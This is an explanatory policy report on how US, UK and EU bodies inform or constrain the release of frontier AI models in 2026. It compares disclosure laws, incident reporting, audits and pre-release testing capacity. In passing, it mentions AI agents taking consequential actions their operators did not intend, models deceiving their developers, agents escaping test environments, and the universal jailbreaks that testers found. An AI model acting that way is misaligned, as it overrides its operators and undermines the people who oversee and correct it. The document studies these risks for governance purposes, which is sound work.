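# Informing or empowering AI regulators: can monitoring alone constrain the release of frontier models?

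## Frontier models, their release and the bodies that examine them

Frontier AI regulation deals with the most capable general-purpose models and the severe harm they might cause. Several governments now have an agency that examines such models, often before the public can use them. People disagree about whether these agencies should only learn what a model can do or also be able to stop a developer from releasing it. The disagreement intensified in June 2026, when the US government forced a company to withdraw a model it had just launched.

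A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mostly rely on the amount of computation used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, gives the main thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models.

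These lines are crude. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS cites, counted three models above the American line (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two. Anthropic's models caused much of the alarm in Washington that spring, but none is among the three, probably because developers disclose so little about training. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he also pointed out that a small, specialised model may turn out to be as dangerous as a very large one.

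### From training to release

A developer first trains the model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusting the weights until the network predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model follows instructions, uses tools and declines certain requests. Testing starts during training and usually continues after launch.

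A developer's staff often use a model before anyone outside the company can. They may have it write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Even at this stage, a model that can act on computer networks can do damage. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), counted weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

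Release means making a model available, to varying degrees, to people outside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it judged the model too good at finding weaknesses in software. In June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company released two versions of a newer model. It gave the public Claude Fable 5 and a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, which lacked the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. Both versions ran as a service that Anthropic could switch off.

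A developer can also publish a model's weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards. Neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies, so the spread of an open-weight model can only be prevented before publication.

### Evaluations and safeguards

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, score the results and compare them with the results of other models or people. Some evaluations measure general ability, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on it, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%.

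A safety agency cares more about whether a model could help somebody do serious damage. For hacking, testers can measure the length of the tasks that a model completes reliably. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well above the trend. Biological risk is harder to test because testers cannot let a volunteer build a weapon. They instead compare how people perform on harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model's help, or ask experts to grade its answers.

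A safeguard is a measure to stop users from drawing on a model's dangerous abilities. The developer may train the model to refuse, run filters over questions and answers, or restrict who gets an account. Users look for jailbreaks, which are ways around these measures. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, the UK institute reported that its testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal" jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's rules, and that it had since come to take longer. The testers could still find some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly robust to jailbreaks.

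An examiner therefore has reason to test a model with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do for somebody who had beaten them or stolen the weights, and with them on, to learn how hard they are to beat. An outside body can test without safeguards only if the developer hands over an unprotected version, which in the United States and Britain depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Government institutes also test models, though mostly with the company's consent, so the Federation of American Scientists slightly overstates the case in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) when it writes that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the company or by vendors it selects.

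### The four risks

Most proposals for regulating frontier models address some or all of four dangers. One is that a model could give an ill-intentioned person the expertise they lack to make biological weapons. Bills usually group chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons with biological ones. In October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, spoke of rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons.

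Mythos made cyberattacks a leading concern in the debate because it could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The same ability helps defenders, who can fix the flaws if they learn of them in time.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Small instances have already occurred. Narayan told Parliament of several incidents over the summer of 2026, at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute, in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, and the operators had typically left theirs working for hours or days.

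Automated AI research is the use of AI models to build better ones. In an essay of 4 June 2026, Anthropic described AI performing a growing share of the company's research tasks and considered a future in which AI fully automates its own development. Each model could then speed up the development of the next, and people might lose control of the result. This danger can arise from internal use alone, before there is a release for a regulator to approve or forbid.

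The law covers the four risks unevenly. CSIS found that every US state bill it compared covers weapons and cyberattacks, and that most of the recent ones cover loss of control. It lists no state bill that treats automated research as a separate risk. The EU's code of practice for developers adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation. American legislators separate catastrophic risk from ordinary harm with a threshold, generally 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

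### CAISI, the UK institute and the EU AI Office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In July 2026 its duties had no basis in statute, and nobody in government or at the companies was legally required to heed it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out. In June, the House Science Committee had voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the office in law, with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

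CAISI's position had weakened by the autumn. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The Department of Commerce explains that President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name remains more familiar.

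The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work with about eight times CAISI's annual budget. It has no statutory right to see a model and no power to stop one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that the institute "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Narayan therefore appealed to developers in October 2026, in a message the Cabinet Office published in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

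The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three bodies whose work on frontier models is backed by statute. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The office oversees these duties, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

### Knowing about a danger and stopping a launch

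Suppose an agency learns, two weeks before launch, that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon. In the agency's tests, people with some laboratory training completed difficult steps with the model that they failed without it. The developer has seen the same results but thinks its safeguards are good enough and intends to launch.

The agency may have only an information right, meaning a legal right to receive reports, see documents, test models or question staff. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with reporting duties for developers, would create such rights, but in late August it was still waiting for a committee to take it up, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). An agency with an information right can ask for more data, repeat the test with the safeguards on, put its findings to the company's leadership, and brief ministers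 and the security services. If the law allows, it can also warn the public. These actions all depend on persuasion, which sometimes works. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found, so developers do take in an examiner's results without a legal order. But a developer that remains unpersuaded can legally launch on the planned day unless another law prevents it.

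If the agency also has a veto, meaning a power to prevent or undo a release, the developer's disagreement no longer settles the matter. Where the law requires prior approval, the agency can block a release by withholding consent, and the developer has to persuade it to approve. Where the law provides for a stop order, the model is released unless the agency acts, so the agency has two weeks to make its case, possibly before a judge.

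The agency can also be wrong. A test with volunteers and stand-in tasks may overstate what a model would contribute to a real attack, and a veto based on that test would keep a useful system from everyone with a good use for it. If the agency is right and cannot act, a great many people may die, and nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. A veto also depends on information, since an agency that had never tested the model would have no reason to object.

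### June 2026

Mythos made this a practical question in Washington. The Trump administration had opposed most regulation of AI, but that spring the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said it was studying an order under which models with serious security implications could be released only after they had "been proven safe". Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was milder. It asks companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before wider release but does not require licensing or clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

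Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, FedScoop reported. The bill would require frontier developers to have a licensed independent auditor but would let them ignore the auditor's recommendations. OpenAI put forward a blueprint for mandatory testing without a veto. Anthropic had argued in an essay of 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and it proposed a legislative framework that would give a regulator binding powers.

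The four positions appeared within about ten days, and in that time the government also stopped a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for all customers. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Officials relied on export controls because no federal statute gave any agency a general power over the release of an AI model.

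## What it means for a regulator to be informed

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, all of which mostly require developers to disclose information. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it rewrote in March 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two because it requires an annual outside audit.

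A regulator's rights to information vary widely in strength. At the weak end, a developer publishes documents whose contents it largely chooses. An agency learns more from confidential reports, and more still if the developer must report incidents by a deadline or submit to an independent audit. The strongest right is a power to demand documents and question staff. The most important questions for a release decision are whether the agency learns of a danger before launch and whether the developer can leave that danger out of what it discloses.

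Illinois adopted the computing and revenue thresholds that California and New York already used. Any developer above the computing threshold has some duties, but most apply only to large developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

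Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
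| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Published documents and confidential summaries

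Each law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The framework covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and how the company uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. The company sets the thresholds itself. The California State Assembly pointed out in an analysis of SB 53 that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

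The developer also publishes a transparency report on each new model, in which a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The report can be published on the day of the launch, so officials may first see the results when the public does. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer to justify its redactions and keep the full version for five years, but no clause entitles the state to read that version.

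Confidential reports go further because they cover models that the public has not seen. About every three months, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to *Scaling Securely*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, so a summary could in principle warn officials before a launch. But if a company used a model internally for six weeks and then released it, both could happen between two summaries. In California, a developer only has to inform the state to switch to another "reasonable" schedule, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. In all three states, officials receive the company's own summary and have no right to see the assessment behind it.

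### Incident reports

A developer has less choice about an incident report because the law sets both the trigger and the deadline, but the law still requires little information. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from internal use.

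All three laws require incident reports only in narrow circumstances. Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the model must have caused catastrophic harm, or have deceived its developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even if thieves copied the weights of the most dangerous model in California, its developer would not have to file an incident report with the state until somebody was hurt. Many of the unintended actions by AI agents that Narayan described to Parliament would probably not qualify either.

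An earlier version of SB 53 was stronger. According to the California State Assembly, legislators limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but under all three laws only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

It is too early to tell how well the system works. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and California's first annual summary, with anonymised and aggregated information, is due in January 2027.

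### Audits

An auditor can see material that a developer would not choose to send. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must, from 2028, give an independent auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports any material deviations from the law's requirements, assesses the developer's internal controls, and signs the findings.

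Suitable auditors may be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects many financial auditors to know too little about AI safety, and many AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

Even a good auditor would check only whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a lax framework can pass by following it. The state then receives only a redacted copy of the report, even if it asks for access. An annual audit is also poorly timed for release decisions, since one that ends in March cannot cover a model that the company finishes in May and launches in June. The audit ranks above the incident report because an outsider writes it, but it may well reach the agency later.

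### Documents and testimony

None of the three state laws gives the receiving office the power to demand a company's internal documents or question its staff. New York's comes closest, because its office can write rules that add reporting duties, for example on what a developer must hand over after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. But a rule takes time to write and applies to every large developer, so it is a poor way to find out about one model due for release next week. An attorney general who sues a developer can obtain documents through the court, but by then the model will usually be on the market.

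Employees can partly fill the gap. California and Illinois protect staff who work on catastrophic risk if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. This may be the only way under the state laws for officials to learn of a finding before launch if the company doesn't want them to. The final RAISE Act has no such protection, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out.

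*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven other contributors, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies verify their claims. By that standard, SB 53 can succeed without ever delaying a launch, because its purpose is to inform later policy. Verification is weak, though, because the Office of Emergency Services has no audit to read and cannot ask for one. The report accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation arrangements and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the matter, including Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino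 Cuéllar at Anthropic.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the draft Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. They left out the draft's sections on the workforce and research, as well as its protections for whistleblowers. They also shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours.

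The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report at launch and report incidents. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must also publish a framework, register, undergo an annual audit and submit a summary of internal-use risks at least every three months, unless it agrees on another schedule with the government. A very large frontier developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". Only a handful of companies are likely to reach that tier. The spending test is meant to catch a rich laboratory with few customers, which the states' revenue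 threshold would miss.

The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and in some ways they would give the government more information than the state laws do. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that an agent's escape from a test environment did not count. A company that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. The bill is muddled on this point, since another clause lets the Under Secretary see the annual audit report only in redacted form.

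Like the one in Illinois, the annual audit tests only whether a company followed its own framework. A verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, which the bill defines as reducing risk enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted method for this. Each applicant for a licence would have to propose its own tests and metrics, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate.

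The verifier would deliver a report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the opinion would reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. The verifier would also have to send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that a new capability or a change to the model undermined an earlier favourable finding. It would have a reason to be frank, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

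This is much better information than any state would get, and some of it could arrive before a release. But the bill does not require a verifier's report before each release, so a company could release a model between reports.

### Can the Under Secretary investigate?

One criticism of the bill is that it creates a channel for reports but no power to investigate them. It gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power and no general right to demand documents or interview staff, all of which are routine for air crash investigators. An incident report has to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it is associated with internal use, unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation.

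The criticism is right about most developers but overstated for the largest. If a very large developer reports that it lost control of a model, the Under Secretary can immediately order an extra assessment. The verifier has a right to access unredacted records and the company's systems and personnel, and the Under Secretary can then request the full report and supporting materials. This amounts to an investigation by proxy, though it depends on a firm that the developer selected and retains.

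If the report instead came from a company with a comparable model and $40 million in revenue, the Under Secretary would have to review it but could not send in a verifier and would have no right to see anything further. The company's staff could contact the department through the reporting channel, which is open to the public, but the bill would not protect their jobs. This matters because a small company can have a dangerous model, and because the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports.

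### Fines for silence and fines for release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that failed to report an incident would face a fine of up to $1 million, with each day of delay counted as a separate violation. The fines could reach $365 million in a year, far more than any state could collect for the same failure. But they only give a company a reason to report. A company that has filed every document on time can still release a dangerous model without owing anything, so a penalty must apply to the release itself to affect it.

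Legislators have twice come close to enacting a restriction on release. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. The California State Assembly noted that SB 53, a later bill, did not include this requirement. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as a strategic shift after criticism that SB 1047 was heavy-handed.

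The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, contained a similar ban. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes it as barring the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It also covered models above $5 million that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025), a first violation could have cost a developer as much as $10 million, and a repeat violation three times that.

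Under either ban, the developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, without having to ask permission, and the attorney general could have sued if it decided badly. The bans would have worked by making the company's lawyers consider that lawsuit before the launch. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the New York bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine report. She had a point, since there is no agreed measure of unreasonable risk and a company might have learned what counted as unreasonable only from a court ruling. The amendments of March 2026, which brought the New York act into line with California's, removed the ban and cut the fines to a tenth.

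The state laws still constrain release, but more weakly. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits SB 53 with holding companies to their commitments, but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". A company that promises not to release a model above a certain biological threshold without particular safeguards, and then does so anyway, has broken the law. The maximum fine, $1 million, is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers. The FRONTIER Act would add daily fines and let the Attorney General seek an injunction, so a court might order a company to keep its promise.

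The company writes its own framework, though, and can change the promises in it. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give developers 30 days after a material change to publish it and explain the reasons. A developer whose new model exceeded a threshold in its framework could apparently raise the threshold, release the model, and publish the change up to 30 days after making it.

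## Compulsory testing without a veto

Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, officials depend on what a developer or its auditor tells them. A government that tests a model itself before release gets better information in time to use it, but may still have no power to stop the launch. Two American schemes from June 2026 take this form. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 makes the testing voluntary, and a proposal from OpenAI would make it compulsory.

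### The voluntary version

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

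A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered five would comply with the order. The period ends when the partners receive the model, and the public may wait longer. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. Early access lets the partners look for weaknesses in their own systems before hackers get the same tool.

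The earlier draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* allowed a longer window of up to 90 days. In May, Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had raised the concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime and slow American companies down. The draft already contained a clause to address that concern, which remains in the final order as section 3(c). Under that clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

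Section 3(c) is weaker than it seems because it governs only how officials may read section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other statutes. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. This is partly why the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the scheme as voluntary in name only.

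The order also provides limited information. Its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could complete the process without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service expects gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the process works. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that even the threshold for a covered model was classified and that developers would learn it only "as appropriate". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House then decided to share the framework only with participating companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported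 that the administration withheld key documents even after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises concentrating authority in the NSA director, who sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

The order offers a procedure to companies that want to cooperate. Because a developer can refuse, the order does not even give the government a right to information.

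### The compulsory version

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It proposes that Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the finished product. It could recommend mitigations, such as a stronger filter, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

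A statute would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed a threshold, which OpenAI leaves for others to define.

The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, which could take years. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

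Compulsory testing would still free a government evaluator from relying on companies' goodwill for access. CAISI had completed more than 40 voluntary evaluations by May 2026, often of models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the independent evaluator METR, said that outside evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Some testers said they were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. An agency with a statutory right to test could report bad results without risking its access to the next model.

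The duty to publish would help too. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, but OpenAI's plan would require the developer to publish the findings. OpenAI sets no date for publication, so the findings might appear only on launch day. Developers could not publish some findings in full, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a nerve agent would itself be dangerous.

OpenAI explains only briefly why it would withhold a veto. It wants developers to remain responsible for their own releases. The company does not spell out the argument for this, but there is a sensible one: a developer with official approval might test less carefully, and after a disaster it could argue in court that the government had cleared the model. OpenAI also wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in frequent, modest steps and correcting problems as they come up. If every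 version had to wait for a decision, developers would probably save up their changes for a few large releases, each harder to assess.

OpenAI also argues that good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". This is a good reason to let universities and private firms test a model alongside CAISI, but it does not explain why nobody should be able to act on what they find. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping the release decision, and its position is a little awkward because it also wants democratic governments to determine the rules. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could help shift frontier safety toward "preventing harm before it occurs", but under OpenAI's plan that depends on developers taking CAISI's advice.

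Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotates OpenAI's document provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which shares the document's title. Khan finds the "mandatory" evaluation close to advisory. In practice, CAISI would be a well-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to find its flaws) with a disclosure rule. A developer that rejected its findings would risk reputational damage at launch and a lawsuit if something went wrong. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophic risk, because holding a developer liable after a biological attack would not undo the harm.

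Khan's most important criticism is that CAISI is most likely to miss the deadline when it has too much to do, so the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Khan concedes that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the release of its model, and that this is a legitimate value.

### When releases begin to pass untested

An agency could easily fall behind. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers, Khan's rough count of frontier laboratories, each submit four models a year, making 20 in all. That pace is plausible, since Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months.

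CAISI has three evaluation teams. Each evaluation takes one team four weeks, so in a 48-week working year each team can complete 12 and CAISI can complete 36. The law gives CAISI six weeks to evaluate a model from the day the developer submits it. After that, the developer may release the model even if CAISI hasn't finished the evaluation.

CAISI seems to have nearly twice the capacity it needs. If the submissions arrive evenly, about one every two and a half weeks, a team is always free and CAISI tests every model on time.

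Now suppose that all five developers submit a model in the same week. The three teams take one model each and finish at the end of week four. They then start on the other two, which they would finish at the end of week eight. But the deadline falls at the end of week six, when those tests are half done, and both developers can launch. If the five developers submitted together every quarter, eight of the year's 20 models would reach the public without a finished test, even though CAISI's teams would be idle for much of the year.

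| Teams | Submissions | Evaluations CAISI can complete in a year | Models released without a finished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 a year, evenly spread | 36 | None |
| 3 | 5 in the same week | 36 | 2 of the 5 |
| 2 | 5 in the same week | 24 | 3 of the 5 |
| 3 | 40 a year, evenly spread | 36 | About 4 a year |

Five submissions in one week is an extreme case, but developers do release models close together. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only 17 days after Fable 5 launched.

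In the last row of the table, CAISI is permanently short of testing capacity. If each developer doubles its output to eight models a year, CAISI receives 40 and can test 36. Once a backlog has formed, about four models a year go untested, however evenly they arrive. Longer tests would be a bigger problem. If harder benchmarks stretched an evaluation to seven weeks, CAISI would miss every deadline, and extra teams would help only if they could divide the work on a single model.

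Evaluations may well get longer. Testers told Axios that bigger tests use more and more computing power, and that limited access to models keeps them from running large evaluations before launch. Khan expects computing to be a smaller constraint for CAISI than paying scarce experts, but the testers' accounts suggest both will matter. The assumed capacity of 36 evaluations a year is also high for an agency that had completed a little over 40 in total.

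CAISI could limit the harm from a backlog by testing the most worrying model first, but it would have to choose before it had tested any of them. A developer that expected a bad result could exploit the backlog by submitting its model when the queue was long. A government that disliked the testing could cut CAISI's budget and let the deadlines pass without repealing the law.

Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, a two-week extension would let three teams test all five models submitted in the same week, delaying two of the launches by two weeks. An extension would not fix a permanent staff shortage. With 40 submissions a year, the backlog would grow until it used up the extension as well, and about four models a year would still go untested unless the agency hired more staff.

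Another part of OpenAI's plan might encourage developers to wait for testing. The company proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that launched after a missed deadline could then lose government customers until somebody had tested its model. A company with large federal contracts might wait a few weeks to avoid that loss, but the proposal would not hold back one that sells mainly to the public.

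### What a waiting period can do

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer may not release a covered model until CAISI has finished its evaluation or the deadline has passed. OpenAI also wants enforceable consequences for companies that fail to meet their safety obligations, so a developer that launched early would presumably face a penalty. The waiting period is therefore a small power to act, but not a veto, because the developer can always release the model eventually. The executive order lacks even this power, since a developer can skip the 30 days.

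The wait is useful mainly because it gives others time to act. Software companies can fix flaws the model has found, and the developer's board can reconsider. An agency that already has a relevant legal power can decide whether to use it. American merger law similarly makes companies wait while officials consider going to court. In June 2026 the government acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale. A compulsory wait would have given it a chance to act before anyone was using the model.

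Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the voluntary review, accept that a long window before release is a real burden in a fast-moving race, because a laboratory that takes part launches later than one that does not. A compulsory rule would remove this disadvantage among American developers but not against foreign ones. The delay would be shorter if developers submitted their models during the weeks when only their own staff were using them. But developers may still be changing the safeguards at that stage, so CAISI might have to test the final version again.

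A waiting period also delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. In the example, CAISI might discover in the second week that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon. If CAISI then finished its evaluation promptly, the developer could launch four weeks early, so a worried agency would do better to keep testing until the deadline. Legislators could remove this incentive by making every developer wait the full six weeks, but that would delay harmless models for no reason. To hold a dangerous model longer than a harmless one, an agency needs a power that depends on its test results.

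## What it means for a regulator to be able to act

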